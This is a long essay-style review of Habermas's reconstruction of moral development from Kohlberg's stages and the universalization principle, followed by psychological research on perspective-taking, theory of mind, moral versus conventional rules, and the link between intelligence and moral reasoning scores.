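A reconstruction is a hypothesis and can be wrong, but unlike most scientific hypotheses, it also provides a standard. We can use a grammar to find mistakes in sentences, but we can't use astronomy to find mistakes in a planet's orbit. A successful reconstruction of moral know-how would therefore describe both how people judge and what it is to judge well. Habermas found the method attractive for this reason, and his critics think this is where he goes wrong.

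### From command to norm to argument

Habermas relied on the American psychologist Robert Selman for the order in which children learn to combine viewpoints. Suppose that Mia and Tom both want the only swing. At six, Mia knows that Tom wants it too, but she has trouble seeing herself as he sees her. A few years later, she expects Tom to think that she'll stay on forever, so she offers to get off after twenty pushes. She can now coordinate the positions of speaker and hearer. By early adolescence, she can add the position of an observer and look at herself and Tom as a third child would. From that position, she can see their arrangement as an instance of a rule about taking turns that would apply to any two children with one swing.

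Habermas thought that children need the observer's position to understand what a norm is. While Mia has only the other two positions, she understands every demand as something a particular person wants. If her father tells her to share, she obeys because she loves him or fears a punishment. Later she notices that other parents tell their children the same thing, and that people would criticise her father if he grabbed things. The demand now seems to come from the group and to apply to anyone in her situation. She understands it as a norm once she also thinks that the group is right to make it and that she would deserve blame even if nobody saw her. In Habermas's terms, she can then distinguish the validity of a norm from the mere fact that someone wills it.

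An adolescent can go further and ask whether the norm ought to be valid. *Pluralizing Universal "Man"* (Gaon, 1998) quotes a thought experiment from Habermas's 1983 essay that compresses adolescence into a single instant. The rules a young person grew up with abruptly lose their "quasi-natural validity". If she can't go back to accepting them just because they exist, she has to work out which of them deserve acceptance. In the end she can rely only on the procedure of choosing among principles by giving reasons. Habermas calls this procedure discourse, in which people temporarily stop acting on a disputed norm and argue about whether it is justified.

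### Deriving the stages

Habermas used the idea of reciprocity to get from these levels of interaction to Kohlberg's stages. A relationship is incompletely reciprocal if each side may expect something of the other but not the same thing, as with a teacher and a pupil. It is completely reciprocal if both may expect the same thing in comparable situations. Habermas thought that reciprocity was part of the structure of interaction, and that anyone able to deal with other people therefore already has the idea and can use it to settle a conflict. He then applied reciprocity to what a child can perceive at each level.

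| Level | What the person can judge | Reciprocity | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Particular acts and the rewards or punishments they bring | Incomplete | 1 |
| I | The same | Complete | 2 |
| II | What particular people expect of one another | Incomplete | 3 |
| II | Whole systems of norms | Incomplete | 4 |
| III | Principles that leave everyone free to pursue private interests | Complete | 5 |
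| III | Principles that each person tests alone, taking people's needs as given | Complete | 6 |
| III | Principles and needs, both open to shared discussion | Complete | 7 (added by Habermas) |

The most convincing part of Habermas's argument is the order of the three levels. At Level I, a child understands what someone expects. At Level II, she understands that people can expect one another to have expectations, which is what a social role involves. At Level III, she can judge norms by other norms. Each level after the first requires thinking about what was understood at the level before, so nobody could judge a norm by a principle without first having the idea of a norm.

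The order within the levels is less secure, because the criterion that separates one stage from the next keeps changing. Stages 1 and 2 differ in how complete the reciprocity is, Stages 3 and 4 in how far the rules reach, and the last three in how people treat needs. Habermas gives the norms of civil law as an example of complete reciprocity, yet derives Stage 4, the law-and-order stage, from incomplete reciprocity. With this much freedom to choose the criterion, a theorist who already knows Kohlberg's list can probably find a way to derive it. Habermas called the derivation a sketch and the logical sequence behind it a conjecture, and both descriptions seem about right.

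### The universalization principle

Someone who has reached the level of discourse still needs a way to tell which norms are valid, and Habermas proposed the universalization principle, usually written (U), for this purpose. Under (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences its general observance is likely to have for each person's interests, and could prefer those consequences to those of the known alternatives.

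Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla live in the same building. Ana is a nurse who works nights, Ben teaches the piano at home, and Carla is retired. Someone proposes silence from ten at night until seven in the morning. The rule treats everyone alike, and Ben can sincerely want everyone to follow it, because he imagines that his neighbours sleep when he does. But Ana can't accept it, because it keeps the building quiet while she is at work and allows piano lessons while she is trying to sleep. A ban on the piano whenever anyone is asleep would suit Ana, but Ben would lose his living.

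So they keep talking. Ana says she could manage with quiet from eight in the morning until two, and Ben says most of his pupils are at school then anyway. Carla says she needs silence all evening, but when Ben asks why, she explains that she rather likes the music and only hates not knowing when it will stop. They agree to allow piano only between two in the afternoon and nine at night. If all three accept this because of the reasons they have heard, the rule passes, at least until someone raises a new objection. It would not pass if the other two had simply outvoted Ana, or if she had agreed because Ben owned the building and she was afraid he would evict her.

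The principle is harder to apply if there is also a baby on the second floor. She has a stake in the rule but can't argue her case, so somebody has to imagine what she would say. Habermas wanted real discussion to replace this sort of imagining, but somebody still has to do it for anyone who can't speak.

People who argue in earnest assume that anyone with something relevant to say may say it, and that the better reason should win, not the bigger threat. Habermas's argument for (U) starts from these assumptions. Someone who argues against them still relies on them, which Habermas calls a performative contradiction. Refusing to argue doesn't help the sceptic much, because he still has to live with other people, and everyday talk rests on similar assumptions. Gaon sets out the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer's objection that (U) is a rule for justifying norms, and such a rule doesn't by itself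 create an obligation to act on them, even if it correctly identifies the fair ones. For example, I can be obliged to hear you out in an argument without being obliged to do anything for you afterwards.

### What one person can't work out alone

One person can carry out Kohlberg's musical-chairs test of reversibility alone, in their head. Ben did something like this when he approved the first rule. He went wrong because he didn't know when Ana sleeps, and he couldn't have worked that out by reasoning. A better reasoner might have thought to ask Ana, but would still have needed her answer. In his introduction to Habermas's 1990 volume, Thomas McCarthy says that arguments inside one person's mind, or a theorist's, are no substitute for real discourse.

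This is also why Habermas added a seventh stage. A Stage 6 reasoner takes people's needs as given and asks whether a rule is fair to them. In Habermas's view, we interpret our needs in ways we learned from our culture, sometimes badly, and other people can help us see that. Carla's sincere belief that she needed silence may be one such interpretation.

By 1983, Habermas had a different doubt about the top of the sequence. McCarthy explains that Habermas now accepted "natural" stages, which psychologists can discover as facts about development, only up to the break with convention. He called the later ones stages of reflection, and ranking them is mainly a task for moral philosophy. This change makes sense. A psychologist can correct a five-year-old who thinks the tall glass holds more water, but if she gives an adult utilitarian a low score for adding up everyone's welfare, she is taking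 a side in a philosophical dispute, and the utilitarian may have a good answer. The change also fits Kohlberg's own twenty-year study, which found little postconventional reasoning.

### Capacity, competence and motive

Habermas matches his three levels of interactive competence with Piaget's preoperational, concrete and formal thought, so cognitive capacity is a precondition of that competence. Children also have to take part in social life to acquire it. He says that someone who has interactive competence at a given level will develop moral judgment at the same level, unless her motives interfere.

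Kohlberg held that logic and perspective-taking were necessary but not sufficient for moral judgment. Habermas goes further and treats interactive competence as sufficient, on one condition. He also sets lower cognitive requirements. For Stage 4, Kohlberg requires established formal operations, while Habermas requires only concrete operations. A ten-year-old who argued well about law and order but failed the pendulum problem would therefore be a counterexample to Kohlberg but not to Habermas.

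The condition about motives also makes his claim hard to refute. If a socially skilled adult reasons crudely about a moral conflict, a defender of the claim can always say that her motives interfered. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure motives separately, and Habermas didn't say how to do that.

Habermas regarded gaps between moral judgment and moral action as frequent and normal. Someone may handle roles and expectations well on an ordinary day, then fall back to a lower level when a real conflict puts her under stress. Sometimes only her actions fall back, and sometimes her judgments do too. In his view, morally good people are those who stay as competent in a conflict as they are when little is at stake.

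Drawing on psychoanalysis, Habermas adds that people hide the gap from themselves. Acting against our own clear judgment makes us anxious, and one way to relieve the anxiety is to stop noticing the conflict. A manager who is about to break her word to a colleague may no longer remember what she said as a promise. In terms of Rest's four components, this would look like poor moral sensitivity, although its cause is a motive. A lesson in spotting moral issues wouldn't help her if she already spots them well when she has nothing to lose.

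In his later work, Habermas held that the gap between moral judgment and action is widest at the principled stage. Gaon quotes him as saying in 1996 that a principled morality provides knowledge meant to guide action but "does not thereby dispose one to act rightly". A person who follows custom has habits and neighbours to support her good conduct. When she starts asking for reasons, she gives up some of that support, and Habermas thought that reasons alone motivate only weakly. Habermas (1998) adds that moral knowledge becomes detached from moral motivation once moral commands lose their religious foundation. Principled morality therefore needs an upbringing that forms a matching conscience, and laws that make most people comply. If he is right, an advance in moral judgment could make people less reliable for a time, because it weakens their old motives before they have new ones.

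Blunden objects that a theory built on the rules of speech is cut off from real activity. He cites the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that every idea already contains an emotional attitude towards its subject. On Vygotsky's view, it is a mistake to think that people first form a judgment and then acquire a motive to act on it. But people sometimes sincerely say they ought to do something and then don't do it, and any theory needs to be able to describe such cases.

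### Does the psychology support the philosophy?

Habermas wanted to use Kohlberg's research to support moral theories built on impartial principles. If children everywhere develop towards principled morality, such theories seem to reflect more than one culture's preferences. According to *Desarrollo moral y filosofía moral* ("Moral development and moral philosophy"), many readers took Kohlberg's psychology as indirect empirical proof that ethics like Kant's was better than rivals such as utilitarianism.

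But Kohlberg used a philosophy of this kind to decide what the highest stages were. Habermas wrote that Kohlberg's path ends in a principled morality in which "we can recognize the main features of discourse ethics". A critic will say this is unsurprising, because Kohlberg took his idea of moral maturity from the same Kantian tradition. The psychologist uses the philosophy to decide which answers to score as advanced and reports that development leads to those answers, and the philosopher then cites the report as support.

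Habermas knew of this objection, and *Desarrollo moral y filosofía moral* quotes and disputes his reply. He accepts that psychologists have to start from a moral theory, but argues that testing their psychological theory also tests the moral theory it assumes. If the research supports the two together, it supports the moral theory too, and in his view the moral theory that best survives such tests deserves priority over its rivals.

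This argument has some merit. Scoring answers by a philosophical standard doesn't guarantee that children will pass through the stages in order. Kohlberg's boys could have skipped stages or gone backwards in large numbers, which would have counted against the theory. Piaget also needed to know that pouring water leaves its amount unchanged before he could describe children as coming to understand it, and few people would call his work circular. But anyone can check Piaget's standard by pouring the water back, without asking children or philosophers, and there is no equally easy way to check a moral standard.

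The reply is also weakest on the highest stages, where Habermas most needs it. The evidence is good for Stages 1 to 4, but almost every moral theory can accept those. A utilitarian and a Kantian both think it is better to consider other people's interests than to think only about punishment. They disagree about the highest stages, where Habermas had already conceded that the ranking must rest mostly on philosophical argument. The ability to put oneself in everyone's place doesn't settle their disagreement, since the British philosopher R. M. Hare, whom *Desarrollo moral y filosofía moral* lists with Kant among the thinkers Kohlberg favoured, started from that exercise and arrived at utilitarianism. Psychological findings can therefore count against a bad account of moral development, but they give discourse ethics little support against its serious competitors.

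Gaon takes this further with a dilemma. If human development naturally tends towards principled morality, Habermas is assuming a goal built into human nature, which he says he rejects. If it doesn't, and this morality depends on particular schools, laws and kinds of upbringing, then he can't justify those institutions by appeal to the outlook they exist to create. The second half seems too strong to me as a general rule of argument, since we also need schools to produce people who can follow a proof, and that doesn't make the proof circular. But people who disagree about schooling can still share a standard for judging proofs, and Habermas set out to show that morality has such a standard too.

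### Can a society learn as a child does?

Habermas extended the theory from individuals to whole societies. *Learning and Communicative Rationality* finds four types of learning in his work, including social evolution, in which societies develop both technologically and morally. A society learns technically when it finds better ways to control nature, and morally when it finds better ways to settle conflicts by agreement. Either kind of progress can happen without the other. Individuals learn first, and the society learns when its laws and institutions incorporate what they have learned, typically because the old ones can no longer cope with some crisis.

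Habermas's best evidence comes from the history of law. In some early societies, an offender's family had to compensate for the damage, whatever the offender had intended. Courts in the first states began to punish people according to their guilt. In modern legal systems, people also ask whether the laws themselves have a justification that citizens could accept. The sequence resembles the one Piaget found in children's judgments of John and his fifteen cups.

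Habermas compared the development of societies to that of children, but a child has to pass from one stage to the next within a single life, while a society consists of people who reason in different ways and are replaced by others who have to learn everything again. The comparison is also insulting if it implies that adults in a village without written law think like European schoolchildren. A person can judge motives subtly and still belong to a community that settles a killing by compensation, perhaps because compensation prevents a feud. And since Habermas's sequence ends with something close to modern Western constitutional law, the circularity objection applies to his account of societies too. He accepted that he had to show his moral principle was more than a prejudice of educated Western men, but he can't use the history of law to show this if he used the principle to decide which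 laws are advanced.

The twentieth century seems to be another counterexample, since some of the most educated and technically capable societies in history carried out mass murder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes how the Second World War destroyed the hope that growing rationality would set people free. Habermas replied that this hope had confused one kind of rationality, skill at controlling things, with rationality as a whole, which also includes the ability to reach an understanding with other people. His distinction protects the theory from simple refutation, but it also means the theory no longer supports the general claim that a society will become more just as it becomes more capable.

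## Do children need cognitive advances before moral ones?

If Kohlberg was right that logic sets a ceiling on moral judgment, nobody should reason at moral Stage 4 without formal operations. To look for exceptions, researchers test the same people on logic and on moral judgment, then count how many fall into each of four groups. In this invented example, 100 adolescents take both tests:

| | Below moral Stage 4 | At moral Stage 4 |
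|---|---|---|
| Without formal operations | 40 | 0 |
| With formal operations | 40 | 20 |

According to the theory, no adolescent who lacks formal operations should be at Stage 4, and none is. If logic and moral stage were unrelated, we would expect about eight of the 40 adolescents without formal operations to be at Stage 4, because a fifth of the whole group is. Finding none is good evidence that the logic comes first. If only five adolescents had lacked formal operations, we would expect just one of them to be at Stage 4 by chance, and finding none would be very weak evidence.

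Real tests also misclassify people. Suppose one in ten adolescents with formal operations has a bad day and fails the logic test. Two of the 20 at Stage 4 then land in the cell that should be empty, even though the theory is true. A harder test would put more people there. If half of the adolescents who can reason hypothetically about other things fail the pendulum problem, ten people land in that cell and the theory looks false. If a test is so easy that everyone passes, the cell will be empty whether or not the theory is true.

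Whether children pass a perspective-taking test also depends on which skill it requires. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, told preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders stories about a boy who empties out his toy box, either to clean his room or to make a mess, and then finds some money or breaks a lamp. The children rated how good or bad the boy was and how good or bad his mother would think he was. In some stories the mother knew what he had intended but not what had happened, or the reverse. Seventeen children allowed for what she didn't know and also expected her to weigh intention and damage differently than they did. Another 11 expected her to weigh things differently but ignored the gaps in her knowledge, and the rest mainly assumed that she would be harsher. Those 11 would pass a test that required only expecting her to weigh things differently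 but fail one that required allowing for what she didn't know, so the choice of test would determine which row of the table they belong in.

Even if no child makes the moral advance without the cognitive one, that doesn't prove the cognitive advance is necessary. People lose their first milk tooth before they learn to drive, for example, but driving doesn't depend on losing teeth. Any ability that usually develops early will look like a prerequisite for those that develop later.

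### Trying to raise children above the ceiling

The best-known study of this kind is *The Development of Formal Operations in Logical and Moral Judgment* (1977), by Deanna Kuhn, Jonas Langer, Kohlberg and Norma Haan. They gave logical problems and moral dilemmas to people from late childhood to middle age, and concluded that formal operations were necessary but not sufficient for principled moral judgment, as Kohlberg had predicted. But both abilities could improve with age without one depending on the other, and such a wide range of ages makes this harder to rule out. Smith (1978), in *Moral Reasoning*, found that logical thinking, perspective-taking and moral reasoning all correlated positively among 100 children aged eight to fourteen, but age alone could explain that.

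Lawrence Walker used a better test, which was to present children with moral reasoning one stage above their own and see who advanced. In a 1979 study, he and Boyd Richards presented Stage 4 arguments to adolescent girls who reasoned at moral Stage 3. The girls with a firmer grasp of formal operations were the ones who moved towards Stage 4. In *Cognitive and Perspective-Taking Prerequisites for Moral Development* (1980), Walker presented Stage 3 arguments to younger children at Stage 2. Those who had both the logic and the perspective-taking that Kohlberg's scheme requires for Stage 3 tended to advance, while those who lacked one or both did not.

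I find these the most persuasive results for a ceiling, because the children started at the same moral stage and heard the same kind of argument. But Walker couldn't randomly assign the prerequisites. The children who had them may also have been more attentive, or more intelligent for their age, and so quicker to learn anything an adult presented. A stronger test would be to teach the logic to a random half of a group of children who lack it, then expose the whole group to the higher moral reasoning. If only the children who learned the logic moved up, it would be hard to deny that the logic mattered.

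Dennis Krebs and Janet Gillmore questioned the pattern in 1982, after testing children on the first stages of logic, perspective-taking and moral judgment. Young children who seem to have the moral stage without the logic count against Kohlberg's view, but they don't disprove it, because they may have found the logic test confusing. Kohlberg's defenders can always give this explanation, so it is weak unless they show that the same child passes an easier test of the same logic.

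Training doesn't always work, either. In Murphy and Wells's *Values Development in an Elementary School Guidance Program*, a school counsellor used role-playing to try to influence children's moral development. The role-playing improved neither their moral reasoning nor their perspective-taking, though older children did better on both.

Schleifer (1971), in *Moral Judgments of Children*, had more success with a narrower aim. He trained the children with the lowest scores for moral maturity to focus on intentions and ignore irrelevant consequences. Their judgments changed at every age he tested. The change lasted and carried over to a new experimenter and new materials, so the children weren't just pleasing the person who had taught them. Many of them had probably already understood intentions before the training, so Piaget's stories about broken cups may make young children look less capable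 than they are.

### Knowing what someone else believes

Since the 1980s, psychologists have mostly studied younger children and focused on theory of mind, a narrower ability than logical stage. Theory of mind is the understanding that people have beliefs, desires and other mental states, which may differ from one's own. In the standard test, children hear a story about a boy called Maxi, who leaves chocolate in a drawer. Someone moves it while he is out. Three-year-olds often say Maxi will look where the chocolate is now. By four or five, most children say he will look in the drawer, because they understand that he has a false belief.

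This ability is a much more plausible prerequisite than formal operations, at least for one kind of moral judgment, because you can't excuse someone for acting on a mistaken belief if you don't realise that people can have one. *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Melanie Killen and others in which a child accidentally throws away something another child wants. Children who failed the standard false-belief tests couldn't correctly say what the first child had intended, and they thought the accident was more wrong and deserved more punishment.

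Lane, Wellman and colleagues (2010), in *Theory of mind and emotion understanding predict moral development in early childhood*, tested 128 children on their understanding of beliefs and emotions at about three and a half, and again two years later. At the second visit, the children also heard three moral dilemmas. In one, Mark is hurrying to a birthday party when he sees a boy who has hurt his leg and needs someone to fetch his parents. The children said what Mark should do and why, then tried to think of reasons for doing the opposite.

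Children who understood false beliefs better at three and a half were more likely, two years later, to give reasons that mentioned other people's feelings. Those who recognised emotions better at that age were more likely to mention physical and material needs, such as the boy's injured leg. At the second visit, the children who best understood that people can hide their feelings gave more of the reasons the researchers considered most advanced, which appealed to social approval, norms or adults' advice. The links were weak (the last had a standardised coefficient of .26, where 0 means no relation), but they remained after the researchers accounted for intelligence and self-control.

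The links between perspective-taking and children's moral reasoning also depended on how Lane and colleagues scored the answers. They found essentially no relation when they counted only the reasons children gave for their own decision, but links appeared when they added the reasons children could think of for the other side. This pattern would make sense if understanding other people gives a child more arguments to choose from, but it is weaker evidence about which arguments the child acts on.

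The scoring also conflicts with Piaget's view of moral progress. It places "He should listen to his mommy" in the most advanced category, whereas Piaget took obedience to adults as a sign of the early, heteronomous outlook. Lane and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that these children rarely mentioned punishment and seemed to treat parents as people who know what is right. That may be so, but a five-year-old who trusts her mother's judgment is still some way from assessing a rule for herself.

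None of the perspective-taking measures predicted what the children thought Mark and the others should decide. About 77% of the children's decisions favoured helping, and only inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first impulse, predicted those decisions. The researchers measured it partly with the game Simon Says. Children who understand Mark's dilemma well may therefore explain it better without being any more inclined to send him for help.

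Perspective-taking may also matter more at some ages than at others. *Moral Development and its Relation to Perspective Taking Ability* (Ittyerah and Mahindra, 1990) compared children aged five to six, eight to nine, and eleven to twelve. Both moral reasoning and perspective-taking improved with age, but perspective-taking had a significant effect on moral reasoning only in the youngest group. This fits the idea that moral reasoning requires a minimum level of perspective-taking, which nearly all older children have reached.

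### Can moral understanding come first?

Almost all of this research assumes that children first learn how minds work and then apply this to morality. Smetana and colleagues tested whether children's moral thinking might also influence their understanding of minds. They interviewed 70 American children, aged between two and a half and just over four at the start, three times over a year. Each time, the children did five theory-of-mind tasks and answered questions about hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling, including whether these would be OK if the teacher didn't see or if all the teachers agreed that children could do them.

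The researchers measured both moral judgment and theory of mind at each interview, so they could test whether one predicted later change in the other. Children who more often said that acts such as hitting would be wrong even if the teacher didn't see did better on theory of mind six months later, controlling for age and earlier scores. This happened in both halves of the year. One possible reason is that moral conflicts make children curious about minds. A girl who thinks a boy was wrong to push her may wonder why he did it, and adults encourage this curiosity when they ask a child to consider how the victim feels. Smetana and colleagues cite earlier work in which children whose parents disciplined them this way understood false beliefs better.

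Theory of mind also predicted later moral judgments, though not always in the expected direction. Children with better theory of mind became more willing to say that teachers could change the rule against hitting, and in the first half of the year they began to favour milder punishments. The researchers interpret this as greater flexibility. A child who understands that people have reasons may imagine that the teachers have some reason for allowing hitting.

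These findings are suggestive, but I wouldn't rely much on any one of them. The sample was small, the researchers ran a separate analysis for each of six kinds of moral question, and one of the effects reversed direction between the first half of the year and the second. They also didn't control for language, which helps children with both sets of questions. Still, the study gives some support to Piaget's view that dealing with other people helps children think, and it challenges the view that cognitive development is the only cause.

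Emotion may also link the two abilities. *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity* (2024) reports that, among 130 Chinese children aged four and five, those with better theory of mind scored higher on moral sensitivity, even after the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence. Empathy accounted for part of that relation in the four-year-olds and all of it in the five-year-olds. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they can't show that understanding a person's mind leads a child to feel for them. But the result fits the everyday observation that people can know someone is upset and not care.

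### Hitting, first names and the teacher's permission

The strongest challenge to Piaget and Kohlberg comes from studies of children who seem too young to make moral judgments. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children about two kinds of rules. Moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, protect people's welfare and rights. Conventional rules, such as what to call the teacher, keep a group organised. According to *Questioning origins* (2025), his main hypothesis is that children distinguish the two from an early age and use a different kind of thinking for each.

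More than 100 studies have followed, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. In these studies, three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong at home and at school, and even where no rule forbids it, "because it hurts." They think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees, and they accept that another school may do things differently.

Young children also act on the distinction. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (2020) cites experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a conventional one. The children enforced moral rules on everyone, but conventional rules only on members of their own group. Children who had only learned to say what adults like to hear probably wouldn't do this.

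The claim that young children think hitting is wrong whatever adults say needs some qualification. In the study by Smetana and colleagues, children said in about 80% of their answers at the first interview that the moral offences would be wrong even if the teacher didn't see them. When the interviewer asked them to imagine that all the teachers had agreed to allow the offences, that figure fell to about 69%, and a year later it was 63%. So in roughly a third of their answers, these children accepted that teachers could make it all right to hit or tease someone. Most of them had some idea that an act can be wrong regardless of what authorities say, but their grasp of it wasn't secure.

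This would show only that Piaget's ages were wrong if children went through the same sequence a few years earlier, first taking every rule as a command and later seeing the reasons for some of them. But Turiel thinks that moral and conventional understanding develop side by side from different experiences. A child learns about hitting by seeing somebody cry, and about forms of address by being corrected, so she need never go through a period of treating the two alike. If he is right, Piaget was wrong about what early morality is like as well as about when it ends.

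But much of Piaget's cognitive explanation survives. The children in Turiel's studies mostly judge simple cases in which one child hurts another without justification. They have more trouble when they have to combine several facts. Smetana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Philip Zelazo and others told children about unusual people who enjoy being hit. Three-year-olds had trouble predicting what would follow, and children got better with age at using both the intention and the outcome to decide how much punishment someone deserved. The textbook section *Moral Judgment* says that research has given some support to Piaget's general vision, and his cognitive explanation seems to be the part that deserves that support.

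Turiel's findings are a bigger problem for Kohlberg. In his scheme, people don't clearly distinguish what is right from what their society requires until they reach the postconventional level. Yet a three-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it is making a simple version of that distinction. Kohlberg's defenders can reply that the Heinz dilemma sets a life against the law, and that no three-year-old could explain which matters more or why. That is true, and it suggests that the ability to settle moral conflicts takes a long time to develop. Children seem to recognise a plain wrong well before they can settle such conflicts.

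Even the first moral judgments require some cognitive advances. To say that hitting is wrong because it hurts, a child has to understand quite a lot, including that other people feel pain and that the blow caused it. But children make these judgments before they develop concrete and formal operations, so those abilities can't be prerequisites for them, though they may contribute to more difficult ones.

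### Children who expect to enjoy breaking the rule

A four-year-old may know that stealing is wrong and still expect the thief to feel pleased. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer finding. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes a typical version of the test, with stories in which a child steals someone's chocolate, pushes another child off a swing, refuses to share a pencil, or fails to help someone who has fallen over. The children said in 99% of their responses that this behavior was not okay. The interviewer then asked how they would feel if they had done it themselves. They expected to feel good in 42% of responses and bad in 40%, and the remaining 18% fell into neither group.

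Children start to expect wrongdoers to feel bad at a fairly consistent age. *The Role of Social Value Orientation in Chinese Adolescents’ Moral Emotion Attribution* says that most children of four or five expect wrongdoers to feel happy, and that this changes at about seven or eight. *When Being Bad Feels Good* (2024), a review of research on positive emotion and antisocial behaviour, puts the change at six or seven.

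One explanation is cognitive. The child is right that the thief has something to be happy about, because he has the chocolate. To say that he also feels guilty, she has to imagine him having two opposite feelings about the same act, which is difficult for a four-year-old. On this explanation, she cares about the victim as much as an older child does, but hasn't yet worked out that the thief could feel both happy and guilty.

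Many researchers instead treat the answers as evidence of moral motivation. They think that a child who expects to feel bad about stealing has made the rule her own, while a child who expects to enjoy the stolen chocolate knows the rule but doesn't yet give it much weight. Asking how she would feel herself gives better evidence of this than asking about a thief in a story, since she might think that other people enjoy stealing but be sure that she wouldn't. *When Being Bad Feels Good* cites a meta-analysis by Tina Malti and Tobias Krettenauer, covering 42 studies and more than 8,000 people aged four to twenty, which found that the emotions people attribute to wrongdoers are related to antisocial behaviour. Even so, the answers may still partly measure how well a child understands mixed feelings.

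Understanding other people better doesn't necessarily make a child more moral. Malti, Gasser and Gutzwiller (2010) ask whether children use their insight into other minds for moral or self-serving purposes. A boy who knows what will upset his sister, for example, can avoid saying it or use it in their next quarrel. Tan, Mikami and colleagues gave 171 children aged three to six several tests of moral action and several of moral evaluation. Children who did well on one action test tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of the evaluation tests, but there were few links between the two kinds of test.

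The study of Chinese adolescents notes recent findings that happy victimizer reasoning also occurs after childhood, in people who can certainly understand mixed feelings. Some of them may be reporting what they would feel, and others may have noticed that people who get away with cheating often seem happy.

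## Do more intelligent people reason better about moral questions?

If moral judgment depends on cognitive development, people who think better than others their age should, on average, also reason better about morality. Kohlberg predicted this, and the research he reviewed seemed to support it. *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning* (Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes, 2016) reports that in 1984 Kohlberg estimated the correlation between intelligence and level of moral reasoning at .30 to .50. Rest had made a similar estimate in 1979.

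Even if that estimate is right, we can't tell from it whether moral reasoning requires intelligence or only benefits from it, because the correlation can be the same in both cases. It is .41 both in the last section's invented table, where logic sets a ceiling on moral judgment, and in the first section's invented example, where there is no ceiling.

### How strong is the link?

The largest recent estimate is lower than Kohlberg's. Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, pooled 18 studies of academic ability and moral reasoning, with 6,992 participants. Every study used the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which gives high scores to people who put the most weight on principled considerations. The average effect size was +0.24.

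Corcoran and colleagues' effect size of 0.24 is an ordinary correlation coefficient, *r*, according to their methods section, so we can compare it directly with Kohlberg's figure. In educational research, "effect size" often means the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.24 on that measure would correspond to a correlation of only about .12.

A correlation of .24 means that academic ability and moral reasoning scores share about 6% of their variance (.24 × .24). The other 94% of the variance in moral reasoning scores comes from other sources, including chance errors in the test. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, we would expect a student who outscores 84% of her peers in academic ability to outscore only about 59% of them in moral reasoning. If we picked two students at random, the academically stronger one would have the higher moral reasoning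 score about 58% of the time. With a correlation of .50, the top of Kohlberg's range, that would rise to 67%.

Only three of the studies used intelligence tests, which may partly explain the lower figure. Nine used the ACT, an American college admission test, or an equivalent, and four used students' grade averages. Grades are a poor substitute because they depend partly on motivation, parents and friends.

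The pooled figure may also understate the link in the general population, because students admitted to college differ less in ability than people in general do. If ability varied only 70% as much among students as among everyone their age, a correlation of .24 among students would correspond to about .33 among everyone their age, which is within Kohlberg's range.

Dunkel and colleagues had a more varied sample and a proper intelligence test. They used records of 106 adolescents who had taken the Wechsler test at age 11 and the DIT at 14. Across the whole sample, intelligence predicted moral reasoning with a standardized coefficient of .32, but the correlation was .56 for the 52 boys and only .11 for the 54 girls. The researchers had predicted a sex difference, arguing that men rely more on reasoning in moral dilemmas and women more on emotion.

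A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance, but the groups are small, and the researchers advise caution for that reason. The girls' result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −.16 and .37, so it doesn't show that intelligence is irrelevant to girls' moral reasoning.

### Is the DIT a vocabulary test?

Someone taking the original DIT has to read six dilemmas and 72 considerations, many of them abstract. Corcoran and colleagues say its manual sets the required reading level at 12 to 13 years. A teenager who reads poorly might therefore pass over a principled consideration because she doesn't understand the sentence, even if she would accept the principle in conversation.

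The main dispute about the Defining Issues Test (DIT) is whether it measures something distinct from verbal ability. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. They scored higher on the DIT than peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. The researchers compared the DIT with measures of verbal ability, other markers of general intelligence and several other psychological variables. The gifted adolescents' advantage appeared to come from their verbal ability, which explained it better than any of the other variables did.

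Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from verbal ability. They advised researchers to include a verbal test in any study of moral reasoning, to show whether the moral test adds information. They went further in a passage that Corcoran and colleagues quote, calling the DIT "simply another way of measuring verbal ability".

Stephen Thoma, Darcia Narvaez, James Rest and Pitt Derryberry replied in 1999. According to Corcoran and colleagues, Thoma's team objected that Sanders's team had judged the DIT partly by its relation to non-cognitive measures, which a test of reasoning shouldn't be expected to predict well. They also reviewed earlier DIT research and argued that neither verbal ability nor political attitudes could account for its results. Thoma later added that a test of reasoning should correlate with other cognitive tests, but that a very high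 correlation would mean it measured nothing they didn't already measure.

Pitt Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*, gave 117 people the DIT and a test that measures crystallised and fluid intelligence separately. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, including vocabulary, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which treats test scores as signs of underlying abilities and estimates how strongly each ability predicts another. The model supported treating moral judgment and intelligence as separate, although crystallised intelligence predicted DIT scores and overlapped with them considerably. Fluid intelligence had a negligible effect on DIT scores in the whole sample.

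This result is awkward for Kohlberg's theory, because formal operations seem closer to fluid intelligence than to vocabulary. A person solves the pendulum problem by working out a method, and a large vocabulary doesn't help much. But Pitt Derryberry and colleagues also found that fluid intelligence mattered more for advanced moral judgment. That fits the theory better, since Kohlberg thought that only the higher moral stages need complete formal operations. The study had 117 participants, few of whom can have been very advanced in moral judgment, so this is weak evidence at best.

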